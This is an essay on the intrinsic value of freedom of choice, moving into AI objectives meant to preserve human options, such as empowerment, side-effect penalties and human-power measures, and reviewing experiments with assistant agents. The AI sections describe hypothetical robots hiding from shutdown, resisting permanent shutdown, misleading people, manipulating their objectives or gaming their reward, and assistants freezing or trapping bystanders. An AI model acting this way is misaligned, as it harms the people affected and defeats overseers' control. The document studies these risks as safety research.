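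The strange conclusion therefore follows if the choice has value, single-option menus offer no choice, and dominated options do not count. This helps Gustafsson's overall case more than it helps his defence of expansions. Anyone who thinks choice is intrinsically valuable has to accept the conclusion or let dominated options count. Sugden comes close to accepting it, but he values hard choices because they develop our faculties, which Gustafsson counts as instrumental value.

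Sen, who rejects no-choice indifference, seems to reject parity too. He thinks it absurd that someone who would choose to read *Cymbeline* is equally unfree whether somebody orders her to read that or a book about a matinee idol. Gustafsson replies that she has no freedom of choice in either case, so its value can't differ between them. He suspects that Sen means a wider kind of freedom, the freedom to lead the life one would choose. That is probably right, but Sen could then say that the wider freedom is what has intrinsic value. {free} could offer more of it than {buy}, and the paradox wouldn't arise.

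One can also deny that the counterexample exists. On a Humean view of rationality, reason never requires anyone to prefer one option to another, so no option dominates any other. Gustafsson points out that this view makes it hard to explain why being offered a second car with a faulty gearbox doesn't make a person's freedom of choice more valuable.

### Carter on the value of freedom as such

The paradox causes the most trouble for people who want the value of choice to depend on what a rational person could prefer. Ian Carter's book *A Measure of Freedom* (1999) defends a kind of value that doesn't depend on this, which he calls *non-specific* value. Freedom has non-specific value if we have reason to want more of it regardless of what it leaves us free to do. It has *specific* value when its value comes from the particular thing a person is free to do, such as criticize the government.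 Carter and Costella (2021) discuss non-specific value in the interview *Grounding Equal Freedom*.

Ronald Dworkin and Will Kymlicka think that only specific freedoms matter, which would leave little reason to ask how free somebody is overall. *Measuring Freedom in Economics and Philosophy* sets out four arguments that Carter gives against them:

- A prisoner who is suddenly released is happy to be free without having any particular action in mind.
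- People's aims change, so freedom is useful even before they know what they will use it for. Freedom may also help a society to discover truths and promote general welfare, as Mill argued.
- Liberals want the state to be neutral between ideas of the good life, so they can't let it decide which freedoms are worth having.
- Autonomy involves taking risks, holding to principles and admitting mistakes. People can do these things in almost any area of life, so autonomy requires freedom in general.

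Non-specific value need not be intrinsic. Money is valuable only for what it buys, but people want more of it before they know what they will buy. The second argument appeals to this kind of value, and its first half repeats the case for flexibility, so Gustafsson could accept it. The prisoner may also be happy because he expects to find good uses for his freedom. The third argument concerns what a state may assume, which doesn't establish what is valuable.

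The argument from autonomy comes closest to showing that freedom is intrinsically valuable, because its premise is that freedom is part of something valuable in itself. But it may not show that more freedom is always better. Joseph Raz, who also thinks that autonomy requires options, holds that an adequate range of them is enough.

Carter has a fairly clear response to Gustafsson's paradox. He describes the extent of freedom as "just the value of freedom measured in terms of freedom itself". On this view, the employee who is allowed to lower her salary has slightly more of something valuable, even though the new options have no specific value for her. Carter would therefore presumably reject the condition about dominated options and accept the drawbacks of doing so.

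In *Choice, freedom, and freedom of choice*, Carter (2004) also argues that a person can have freedom without freedom of choice, and can gain one without gaining the other. If so, freedom might have intrinsic value even if Gustafsson is right about freedom of choice.

### Carter on variety

If freedom as such is valuable, we need a way to measure how much of it people have. Carter starts from the philosopher Hillel Steiner's formula, F/(F + U), where F is the number of actions that nobody prevents a person from performing and U is the number that somebody prevents.

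Carter counts each action as a bodily movement, weighted by the region of space and time that it and its foreseeable consequences would occupy. If one person can start an avalanche by clapping and another can't, the first person's clap counts for more. When two actions would have overlapping consequences, the overlap counts only once. For example, being able to fire a gun with the left hand adds little for someone who can fire the same shot with the right. Carter also divides space and time into small units, so the number of possible movements is finite.

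The measure doesn't include variety as a separate factor. Philosophers such as Charles Taylor think that a new option adds much to freedom only if it differs significantly from the others, and that which differences are significant depends on people's purposes. Carter objects that a measure based on the value of the options ends up measuring those values instead of freedom. If it matters that people can pursue important purposes, we can say so without mentioning how free they are overall. He makes the same objection to Matthew Kramer's compromise, which multiplies the physical extent of the available actions by factors that reflect their value.

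Carter still wants to explain why 21 brands of detergent don't seem to offer much more freedom than seven. He argues that washing clothes with one brand has nearly the same physical consequences as washing them with another. Similarly, journeys in a blue car and a red car overlap far more with each other than with a journey by train. Varied options therefore tend to score higher, without anyone having to judge how varied they are.

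*Measuring Freedom in Economics and Philosophy* contains two good counterexamples. In one city, every affordable restaurant is a pizzeria or serves pasta, while another city has just as many restaurants, but they are Korean, Peruvian, French and so on. The second city plainly offers more variety, yet meals at two distant pizzerias needn't overlap any more than meals at neighbouring Thai and Korean restaurants. Conversely, someone at a computer can watch a film, mark essays or play chess, which are very different activities but happen in the same chair with similar movements.

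Physical overlap works for the train and the cars partly because means of transport differ mainly in physical ways. It is less promising for careers or opinions.

The case against including variety directly also has a gap, as *Measuring Freedom in Economics and Philosophy* points out. Carter's argument counts against rewarding good options, but it doesn't rule out rewarding different ones. We could measure how dissimilar two options are by how likely people are to prefer one to the other, or by how strong we expect their preferences to be. Neither measure requires us to decide which option is better.

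Carter's own standards seem to allow a measure of variety based on how strongly people's preferences divide over two options. In the interview, he says that a measure of freedom should be *value-free*, meaning that its definition contains no ethical terms, though the reasons for choosing it may be ethical. He uses this distinction against Sugden's argument that there is no neutral way to measure action. How strongly preferences divide is a fact about people, so a measure based on it could be value-free in Carter's sense.

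A measure of dissimilarity based only on how likely people are to have a preference between two options might count a blue car and a red car as very dissimilar, since many people care a little about colour. Using the strength of preferences would be better, but it would make one person's freedom depend on other people's tastes. Still, variety could be part of the extent of freedom, and it would then share whatever non-specific value freedom has.

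### Do people value choosing?

Economists have run experiments to test whether people value choice for its own sake. These experiments have to separate any value people place on deciding itself from the value of the better results they expect it to bring.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, developed a method for testing whether people value the right to decide beyond its instrumental benefit. They found that a large majority of their subjects did. They think this may help explain why managers value power, why some people become self-employed and why reassigning decisions within an organization is often hard.

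*On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) reports experiments in France and Japan that compared three possible motives for valuing control: a desire for independence from others, for power and for self-reliance. Subjects in both countries placed a significant intrinsic value on control, but self-reliance was the only significant motive in either.

These findings mainly concern who decides rather than which options are available. A commuter might insist on choosing between the blue car and the red car herself but not care whether the train is also available. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that people value control than that they value variety.

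They also use "intrinsic" in a narrower sense than Gustafsson does. An experiment can remove the practical advantages of deciding for oneself, but participants may still pay for control out of habit, because they have usually done better by relying on themselves. Or they may pay because they enjoy being in control, in which case control is a means to enjoyment.

Even if people value choice for its own sake, they could be mistaken. Bartling and colleagues suggest that their method could ground concepts such as freedom of choice in observed behaviour. The method could show how much people want freedom, and on many views of welfare, the fact that people want it is a good reason to give it to them. But Gustafsson asks whether freedom is worth wanting for its own sake, and he can accept that most people think it is.

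Evidence that people avoid larger menus would be just as inconclusive. They might dislike comparing many options, fear regret or expect to give in to temptation. Choice could still have intrinsic value that these drawbacks outweigh. A dislike of comparing many options isn't a problem for Gustafsson's argument, which requires no menu with more than three.

Experiments could be more useful for finding out which of his conditions people reject. Researchers could fix the price of insurance and let subjects choose between the menus {free} and {buy, skip, free}, making sure they understand all three options. Subjects who pay a little for the larger menu, and then take the free insurance, would be acting as if dominated options had value. Subjects who pay to keep free insurance from being added to {buy, skip} would be acting as if a better option could spoil a valuable choice.

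## AI objectives that preserve human options

Gustafsson grants that freedom of choice usually helps people get what they want, even if it has no value in itself. That is reason enough for an artificial intelligence (AI) system to protect people's options, because the system often doesn't know what they want.

Designers commonly direct an AI system with a *reward function*, which gives each action in each situation a number for the system to maximize. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, point out that this function is easy to get wrong. If a factory robot breaks expensive equipment because of a mistake in the function, correcting it afterwards doesn't mend the equipment. They suggest that the robot should stay able to pursue many arbitrary objectives, since it will then probably stay able to pursue the right one, even if nobody has specified what that is.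 This resembles the argument for flexibility that goes back to Koopmans, except that here a machine keeps options open for someone else.

### Serving present wishes

*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, a summary of a 2023 preprint, argues that even if an AI system knows exactly what people want now, serving those intentions will narrow what they can choose later, because the system's help also changes their goals and values.

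In the simulation behind this claim, a person repeatedly picks one of four actions that are equally rewarding in the long run. The value of each action drifts at random. An AI system works out which action is best and nudges the values, with a force only 1/200 as strong as the random drift. Over 10,000 steps, the person comes to rely on a single action.

This isn't very surprising, since repeated small nudges towards the same action add up, while random changes largely cancel out. The person can still take all four actions, so her menu ranks the same by cardinality, but three of them are no longer worth taking. She also ends up with much more reward than before, so the change is bad only if variety matters in itself or if she might need the other actions later.

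A commenter on the summary objects that people value having several good options, so a system that learned their values properly would protect those options anyway. One reply is that human values are flexible enough to wear away, so designers should give agency priority and keep it out of the ordinary optimization. Designers who follow this advice need a way to measure people's options.

### Empowerment

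The oldest measure that AI researchers have considered for this purpose is *empowerment*. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, who had introduced it three years earlier, say that it essentially quantifies the options available and visible to an organism. It is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about what its sensors register later. For n steps, *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* gives the formula

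E = max_p I(S_{t+n}; A_t, …, A_{t+n−1}).

Here I is *mutual information*, the number of bits by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the later sensor state S. The maximum is over every way p of randomizing among sequences of actions A. The best p serves only to measure how much the agent could influence S. *Empowerment* (2013) stresses that this p differs from how an agent acts when it seeks empowerment.

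If every action has a definite result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable results. A commuter has 1 bit of empowerment if she can bring about two different results, and 2 bits if she can bring about four. If a machine hands out train tickets and car keys at random, whichever button she presses, she has 0 bits.

The measure depends on what the sensors register. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), a designer chooses a sensor that determines which parts of the future state count. If the sensor ignores colour, {blue car, red car} has 0 bits and {train, red car} has 1 bit. This gives the right answer about the commuter, but only because the designer has already decided that colour doesn't matter.

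Empowerment also doesn't depend on a person's goals. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that an assistant maximizing a person's empowerment can choose to give her influence over things that are irrelevant to all her possible goals, even when it could let her attain all of them. For example, a panel with one button for the train and one for the car gives her 1 bit of empowerment, while a panel with ten switches that each control a small lamp gives her 10, even if she cares only about how she travels. Secretly swapping the wires behind the train and car buttons would also leave her empowerment unchanged, although she would then always get the wrong journey.

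### The machine's own options

Two later measures aim to stop AI systems from doing needless damage. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare the states a system can still reach with those it could have reached by doing nothing. Let R(x; y) be the system's best chance of getting from state x to state y, discounted for the number of steps. If the system is in state s and would otherwise have been in state s′, the *relative reachability* penalty is the average, over all states y, of

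max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0).

The penalty counts only losses of options. The designer subtracts a multiple of it from the reward for the task. A robot can then break eggs for an omelette, because the task requires it, but has reason to walk around a vase rather than break it to save a few steps.

The penalty averages over states, so it shares some of the problems of counting. Suppose a room has ten vases, each either whole or broken beyond repair, and ignore everything else in it. Without discounting, a robot that has broken nothing can reach all 1,024 combinations. Breaking one vase leaves 512 of them, a penalty of ½, while breaking all ten leaves one, a penalty of just under 1. The first vase adds about as much to the penalty as the other nine together. If we instead took the logarithm of the number of reachable states, as empowerment does, each broken vase would reduce the result by exactly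 1 bit.

Turner and colleagues' *attainable utility preservation* replaces the states with a list of additional reward functions. For each one, Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the system could collect after taking action a in state s, and Q_i(s, ∅) is the most it could collect after doing nothing for one step. The system then maximizes

R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅),

where R is the reward for its task and λ determines how cautious it is. Gains count as well as losses. Otherwise, a robot that expected people to switch it off could hide from them without any penalty.

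The additional functions can be random, and five of them were enough in one of Turner and colleagues' simple simulations. Each function contributes the value of the best outcome still attainable under it, much as each possible taste does in expected indirect utility. But completely random functions don't reflect which outcomes are alike. If the rewards for k outcomes are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the best of them is worth k/(k + 1) on average. This average depends only on k, so for a single choice among outcomes without risk, ranking menus by it is the same as counting their outcomes.

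Both measures concern what the machine can do. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that neither measures what people can do. Suppose a robot locks the railway station and keeps the key. It can still get to every platform, so the penalty may be close to zero, but commuters can no longer take the train. The objection is less of a problem for Turner and colleagues, who mainly want the robot to be able to do the right thing once its designers have corrected it.

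### Counting the goals a person can attain

Heitzig and Potham's robot has a model of how the world works and a list of goals that each person might have. A goal is a set of states of the world, such as all those in which the commuter has arrived at work by train. The robot only needs to predict how she would act if she had each goal, and doesn't try to find out which one she actually has.

The robot first calculates her *capability* C_g for each goal g, which is the chance that she would attain the goal if she pursued it, discounted for delay. C_g is 1 if she has already attained the goal and 0 if the process has ended without it. Otherwise, it is γ times the average capability at the next step, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, an 80% chance of success in exactly two steps gives a capability of 0.99² × 0.8, or about 0.78.

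Her individual power, in bits, is then

I = log₂ Σ C_g^ζ,

summing over all her possible goals, with ζ greater than 1. Their earlier paper, Heitzig and Potham (2025), *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, has an example that shows the effect of ζ. One person can choose between two certain outcomes, and another can choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all. If we ignore delay and set ζ = 2, the first sum is 1 + 1 = 2 and the second is 4 × (½)² = 1, so the first person has 1 bit and the second has none. With ζ = 1 they would tie.

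The 2026 paper derives the formula from seven axioms, which do their work in four steps:

- Power depends on how many goals have each level of capability, regardless of which goals they are. It increases with every capability. A goal for which the person is equally capable in two situations doesn't affect how they compare, and adding an unreachable goal changes nothing. Power must then be an increasing function of a sum with one term for each goal.
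- Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. The terms must therefore grow faster and faster as capability rises.
- Discounting all capabilities by the same factor never changes a ranking. Each term must then be a power of the capability, C_g^ζ, and the previous step requires ζ > 1.
- If a person faces two unrelated situations, her total power is the sum of her power in each. This leads to the logarithm. For example, three goals in one situation and four in another make twelve combinations, and log₂ 12 = log₂ 3 + log₂ 4.

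The axioms behind capability itself leave more open. They still allow several formulas, and Heitzig and Potham choose the simplest.

They recommend ζ = 2, partly because it makes the scale symmetrical. Someone who can bring about any one of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits, and someone who gets one of the k at random whatever she does has −log₂ k. But their theory requires that a person's present state always meets at least one of her possible goals, which rules out negative power, so the symmetry argument relies on cases the theory excludes.

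One objection to expected indirect utility was that it treats a commuter who chooses her own journey the same as one whose journey is chosen by an official who predicts her taste. Heitzig and Potham's model excludes such an official, because the robot and other people can respond to a person's goal only through what she does. The model therefore avoids the objection but doesn't answer it, since real AI systems may become good at such predictions.

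### The best size of a menu

A longer menu would do no harm if people always picked the option they wanted, but Heitzig and Potham allow for mistakes. Suppose the robot can offer any number k of options, each attaining a different goal. The person is *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning she picks each option with probability proportional to e^(βv), where v is its value to her. The option that attains her goal has value 1 and the others have value 0, so a higher β means fewer mistakes.

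She picks the right option with probability C = e^β/(e^β + k − 1), whichever goal she has. Her power is

log₂(kC^ζ) = log₂ k + ζ log₂ e^β − ζ log₂(e^β + k − 1).

A new option adds a goal but makes mistakes more likely. The two effects balance when 1/k = ζ/(e^β + k − 1), so the best size is

k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1).

With β = 3 and ζ = 2, this is about 19:

| Options | Chance of picking the right one | Power in bits |
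|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 95% | 0.86 |
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 |
| 10 | 69% | 2.25 |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 |
| 50 | 29% | 2.08 |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 |

Heitzig and Potham conclude that their robot will avoid overwhelming people, while one that maximizes empowerment would offer as many options as possible. This seems too generous to their robot, because with 19 options the person picks the wrong one 47% of the time, which most people would find overwhelming. Changing β doesn't help much. At the best menu size, the chance of picking the right option is (1 − 1/ζ) × e^β/(e^β − 1), so with ζ = 2 it is only slightly above one half for anyone fairly good at choosing. Raising ζ to 3 would reduce the best menu to nine or ten options and raise that chance to about 70%.

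Under this formula, people who choose very unreliably get no choice at all. With ζ = 2, two options are better than one only if the person would get what she wanted more than about 71% of the time, so strict monotonicity fails. The formula also implies that Bob has less power if he can pursue either medicine or farming with a 70% chance of success than if he can only become a farmer but is certain to succeed. That may be reasonable if Bob mainly needs security, but it is odd in a measure of how much choice he has.

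If the robot allows for human mistakes, it has a good reason to check its instructions. Suppose a person wants it to do either A or B, makes a mistake 10% of the time, and has to start again whenever an answer contradicts her order. With γ = 0.99, her capability is 0.89 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for confirmation once, and 0.958 if it asks twice. The robot would therefore ask once and then obey.

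### Sharing power between people

To combine the power of several people, Heitzig and Potham use

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI_h),

where I_h is the power of person h and ξ is a positive number that determines how much inequality matters. People with little power contribute most to the sum, while someone with unlimited power contributes nothing.

This gives a person's last choice some protection. Suppose ξ = 1 and two commuters have 1 bit each, so the sum is ½ + ½ = 1. If the robot removes the first commuter's choice, her term alone is 1, so no gain for the other commuter can make up for it. But gains for two people can outweigh one person's loss. If three commuters have 1 bit each, and one loses her choice while the other two rise to 3 bits, the sum falls from 1.5 to 1.25, so P increases.

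In general, the protection holds against gains to at most 2^ξ − 1 other people. Heitzig and Potham defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights. ξ would have to be about 33 for the protection to hold against gains to everyone else in a world of eight billion people.

Two further formulas combine P over time and over uncertain futures. Heitzig and Potham choose versions that count periods of low power heavily and discourage gambling. They expect the measure to miss some important aspects of power, so they have the robot favor high-scoring actions without always taking the best one.

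### Counting again

Heitzig and Potham borrow several axioms from welfare economics but do not compare their measure with the freedom rankings discussed above, so the two comparisons that follow are not theirs.

If each option attains its own separate goal for certain, k options give log₂ k bits. This produces the cardinality ranking, because the logarithm increases with k. The commuter gets 1 bit from either {train, red car} or {blue car, red car}. Heitzig and Potham's first two axioms are enough for this result, because if every goal is either certain or unreachable, a measure that ignores which goals are which can depend only on how many are certain.

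Second, a goal can be a set of outcomes that several options attain, such as going by car. If a person picks without mistakes or delay, the sum inside the logarithm is the number of goals that at least one option on her menu attains. This is Nehring and Puppe's formula with goals as attributes, each with a weight of 1. Suppose the commuter's possible goals are to go by rail, go by car, travel in something blue and travel in something red. The menus {blue car, red car} and {train, red car} each attain three of these goals, so they still tie.

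The varied menu does better if the list has more goals that only the train attains. If the list has five such goals, four that any car attains, and one for each colour, the varied menu wins by 10 to 6, as it did with the earlier attribute weights. Including several similar goals therefore has the same effect as giving an attribute more weight.

A designer might try to stay neutral by treating every possible set of outcomes as a goal. With n outcomes, a menu of k options then attains 2ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ of these goals. If there are three journeys, any single option attains four goals, any pair attains six and the full menu attains seven. The number of goals attained again depends only on the size of the menu, so complete neutrality about goals also leads to ranking menus by counting their options.

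Near-identical goals can inflate the score. If the list has a separate goal for each of ten shades of grey, ten grey cars give the commuter about 3.3 bits, while a train, a bus, a bicycle and one car give her only 2. A robot maximizing her power would deliver the ten cars rather than restore the other services.

Inflated scores can also harm the person who has them. Suppose two commuters can each travel by train or car, but the list contains eight versions of each of the second commuter's goals. The first commuter then has 1 bit and the second has 4. With ξ = 1, losing one journey adds 1/2 to the sum for the first commuter but only 1/16 for the second. If one of them has to lose the train, the robot will prefer to take it from the second commuter, only because the list describes her goals in more detail.

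### Goals, expectations and shutdown

Heitzig and Potham warn that mistakes or manipulation could distort the list of goals, for instance by dividing some goals into many more variations than others. They consider removing the designer's discretion by making every state in the robot's model a separate goal. But in their 2025 paper they had called single-state goals implausibly specific and noted that the list would work poorly when the model became more detailed. For example, if the model starts to record which of eight seats a passenger takes, one train journey becomes eight goals.

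They also suggest weighting each goal by how likely the person is to have it, and having the robot update these weights as it observes her. Few people have strong wishes about shades of grey, so this could reduce the problem. But the robot would again depend on guesses about what people want, which could be wrong.

The robot might influence the list. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that a robot with this kind of objective can manipulate the choice of goals the objective uses, and they do not claim that either empowerment or individual power is a safe objective on its own. Heitzig and Potham fear that training could give the robot convenient but inaccurate models, especially of how people behave, which would lead it to overestimate what people can achieve. They call for thorough, independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach.

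Even with a more accurate model, the robot might still have an incentive to mislead people about one another if true beliefs would make their goals harder to attain. For example, commuters who correctly expect everyone else to drive may all drive too, while a false report that most people are taking the train might lead to a better result. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the robot for any difference between people's beliefs about each other's behaviour and its own predictions. They also expect that such a robot would often resist permanent shutdown, because people would lose its help.

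## Studies of AI systems that assist or choose for people

Researchers have trained assistants on simpler objectives than Heitzig and Potham's and measured how well they help. Most of these experiments use simulated people.

### Giving another agent more choice

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained a helper to increase the choices open to another agent, the leader, without telling it what the leader wanted. They measured the leader's choice in three ways:

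- *Discrete choice* is the number of states the leader can reach in n steps.
- *Entropic choice* is the Shannon entropy of its state after n steps.
- *Immediate choice* is the entropy of its next action.

Discrete choice applies the cardinality ranking to states. The two entropies also depend on what the leader tends to do. If the commuter always takes the train, her immediate choice is 0 bits, however many other options she has. Someone who picks among three journeys at random has about 1.6 bits. A helper could therefore increase immediate choice by making people less decisive.

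The simplest tests used a grid. In one, the leader could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that opened a door. The helper learned to do this if it looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the future. In another, the apple lay in a dead end and the leader needed no help. A helper that looked only a short way ahead but still gave weight to the future blocked the entrance, because a dead end offers few places to go. When the helper was rewarded for the leader's success, the leader always got the apple.

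Two larger tests used only immediate choice. In a foraging game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. The helper served the leader about as well as one that received the leader's reward, and far better than one that acted at random. In a game of tag, three helpers protected the leader from pursuers better than helpers that received the leader's reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect the reason is that the leader's choice gives feedback at every step, while its reward changes mainly when a pursuer catches it. In both games, though, the researchers calculated the leader's choice directly from its decision rule, which would be impossible with a person.

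### Assistance without inferring goals

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, trained assistants to maximize *effective empowerment*. This version of empowerment is calculated from how the person and the assistant actually behave, rather than from the best possible way of randomizing the person's actions.

High effective empowerment provably guarantees the person a minimum average reward over a long enough horizon, assuming that she can reach every state and that her possible rewards cover all the states evenly. The assumption about rewards is strong. It is much like treating every possible set of outcomes as a goal, which led back to ranking menus by counting their options.

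In the first test, a simulated person walked to a goal while the assistant moved blocks out of the way. With two blocks, the new method did about as well as Assistance via Empowerment (AvE), an earlier method that estimates empowerment from random simulations. With more blocks, up to ten, the new method did much better than AvE, which did worse than an assistant that acted at random.

The second test was Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare dishes together. The simulated cook had learned to play by imitation. The average scores in three kitchens were:

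| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | AvE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method had the highest score in every kitchen, beating the random assistant by between 21% and 40%. But the other two trained assistants were weak baselines, since neither clearly beat the random assistant in any kitchen, and both did much worse than it in the cramped room.

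Myers and colleagues warn that maximizing empowerment can conflict with what a person wants. For example, an assistant shouldn't try to stop a couple from having a child just because they could then go to fewer places on holiday. The helper that blocked the dead end made this kind of mistake, since it preserved the leader's options by keeping the leader from its goal.

### A test with programmers

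Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, tested a related idea with human programmers. Their assistant suggests code. It is supposed to write the predictable parts and stop when the programmer has a real decision to make.

To train the assistant, they cut off an existing program at a random point and use a language model to calculate the probability of the remaining text. The assistant learns to write the longest stretch whose probability stays above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5, the first three have a combined probability of about 0.85, but adding the fourth reduces it to about 0.42. The assistant therefore learns to write the first three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

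In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to a baseline. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often and deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. When another language model took the programmer's place, the success rate on difficult coding problems was on average 192% higher with this assistant than with one that had ordinary fine-tuning.

The study was small, but it is good evidence that an assistant can help people without inferring their goals. It is weaker evidence that greater empowerment explains the benefit, because the training method measures how predictable the text is rather than what the programmer could do next. The assistant also made 38% fewer suggestions, and people may like an assistant that interrupts less. The language model also affects what counts as a real decision. If nearly everyone would write the same line, the assistant suggests it even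 to a programmer who wants something else, although she can reject it.

### Losses to bystanders

An assistant that gives its user more options can take options away from somebody else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues studied this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), using five-by-five grids with walls and boxes. A user and a bystander walk to their own goals, and each earns a point and gets a new goal after reaching one. The assistant learns to help the user, and its objective ignores the bystander.

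They measure the bystander's loss by comparing her effective empowerment over an episode with what it would be if the assistant acted at random. To estimate her empowerment, they try each of her possible first moves, let everyone move at random for two more steps, and record how much her first move affects where she ends up. Because the assistant also moves at random in these trials, the estimate detects a blockade only once it is in place.

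Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant and trained each assistant with two objectives. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment:

| What the assistant can do | Maximizing the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
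| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives differ significantly only in the last two rows. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as interference, which it can remove by freezing her. The empowerment assistant has less reason to freeze her because its calculation already assumes that she moves at random.

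Under this definition, any drop counts as a loss, however small. An assistant that affected the bystander haphazardly would cause a drop in about half the layouts, so the rates near 50% are less worrying than the 96%. The random assistant in the last row presumably also freezes the bystander sometimes, which makes it harder for a trained assistant to do worse than it and makes the 96% even more striking.

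The program that generates the layouts boxes the user in and keeps the bystander's first goal within her reach, so that the assistant has a problem to fix and a loss to the bystander is possible. The rates are therefore not estimates of how often such losses would happen elsewhere.

In one case, the bystander lost out because an assistant that could only push boxes ended up standing on her goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the assistant could move any box but left the bystander trapped in a corner, because freeing her did nothing for the user. This was a loss by Yang and colleagues' measure, because its baseline is a random assistant, which would sometimes free her by accident. She lost nothing relative to the baseline in Krakovna and colleagues' penalty, which is an assistant that does nothing.

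In a further test with 110 layouts, assistants that considered only the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's in 106. Adding the bystander's empowerment to the objective increased her empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the others. With this joint objective, she also earned more points, but the user earned fewer.

The joint objective gives both people equal weight, though Yang and colleagues acknowledge that no weighting is obviously correct. A simple sum also lets a large gain for the user outweigh the loss of the bystander's last choice. Heitzig and Potham's way of combining people's power would prevent this when only two people are involved.

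### From small grids to powerful systems

Simulations like these are most useful for finding faults in an objective. An assistant can block a corridor or freeze a bystander without cunning or ill will if its objective rewards doing so. Greater skill at pursuing the same objective may or may not remove the fault. Franzmeyer and colleagues' helper stopped blocking the dead end when it looked further ahead. In the same test, however, AvE kept out of the way when it looked one step ahead and blocked the path when it looked three or twelve steps ahead. Neither result is a safe basis for predicting what a much more capable system would do.

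The successes are harder to generalize because the assistants in the games and grids could move boxes, carry ingredients or stand in someone's way, but could not persuade people, influence which goals the objective includes or resist being switched off. Those three abilities are among the main worries about more powerful systems.

Yang and colleagues found that bystanders' losses did not rise steadily with the assistant's capability, but a more capable assistant in their study was one with more ways to move boxes or freeze someone. All the assistants learned by the same method, and the simulated people never changed their strategy in response. The finding is therefore little evidence about a system that can plan better than the people around it.

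A capable system might also exploit the way its designers measure empowerment. Myers and colleagues warn that an assistant able to restrict its own observations could earn reward without helping. This seems more likely in large environments, where designers have to rely on approximations.

### Leaving the choice to an agent

In *The Basic B*** Effect*, Matz, Horton and Goethals (2025) studied agents that choose on people's behalf. Their first study used data from 1,000 American Facebook users. A language model repeatedly chose between two pages that a user already followed. The generic agent received no information about the user, while the personal agent received the user's age and gender, ten other pages and a summary of the user's posts. The baseline picked one page from each pair at random.

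Both agents chose more popular pages than the baseline did. The effect was larger for the generic agent (d = 0.21) than for the personal one (d = 0.08), where d is the difference in standard deviations. But the personal agent reduced the variety of topics more, by 0.31 compared with 0.21 for the generic agent.

A random pick is an imperfect substitute for a human choice, since the user might also have preferred the more popular page. The second study, which Matz and colleagues added in a later version, compares the agents with people's actual choices. 348 people each chose at least ten items from lists of 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts. Agents then chose the same number of items from the same lists. The personal agents had a summary of the person's past conversations with ChatGPT, the items the person had just chosen, or both.

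Matz and colleagues measured three things. *Distinctiveness* is higher when the chosen items are less popular with the public. *Topical diversity* is the Shannon entropy of the categories they come from. *Psychological diversity* is the average dissimilarity between their descriptions. The table shows how some of the agents differed from people's own choices, in standard deviations:

| Agent | Distinctiveness | Topical diversity | Psychological diversity |
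|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, all items at once | −1.4 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Generic, one item at a time | −1.6 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| Personal (conversations), all at once | +0.5 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Personal (conversations), one at a time | +0.4 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Personal (past choices), one at a time | +0.3 | −1.4 | −0.9 |

Matz and colleagues mainly compare the agents in the first and third rows. The generic agent picked a wider range of popular things, increasing both psychological and topical diversity (d = 0.29 for each). The personal agent picked unusual things from a narrower range, which reduced psychological diversity (d = −0.18) and left topical diversity about the same.

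The generic agent's advantage in diversity disappeared when it chose one item at a time, so these results don't show that generic agents broaden people's choices in general. The measure of psychological diversity is an average distance between pairs, and Mironov and Prokhorenkova showed that such a measure can give high scores to clusters of duplicates.

More importantly, the study measured choices, not menus. People and agents could choose from the same catalogue, except that some agents had to avoid items the person had already chosen. Someone who can overrule her agent has at least as many options as before, even if the agent's choices are all alike. Uniform choices don't show that anyone's menu is small, as with the four commuters who all take the train.

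The study changed the order in which people saw the items, but not which items were on the menu. When a language model ordered the list for each person, people chose items that were slightly more popular than those they chose from a randomly ordered list, but their choices were no less diverse.

### When the system misreads the menu

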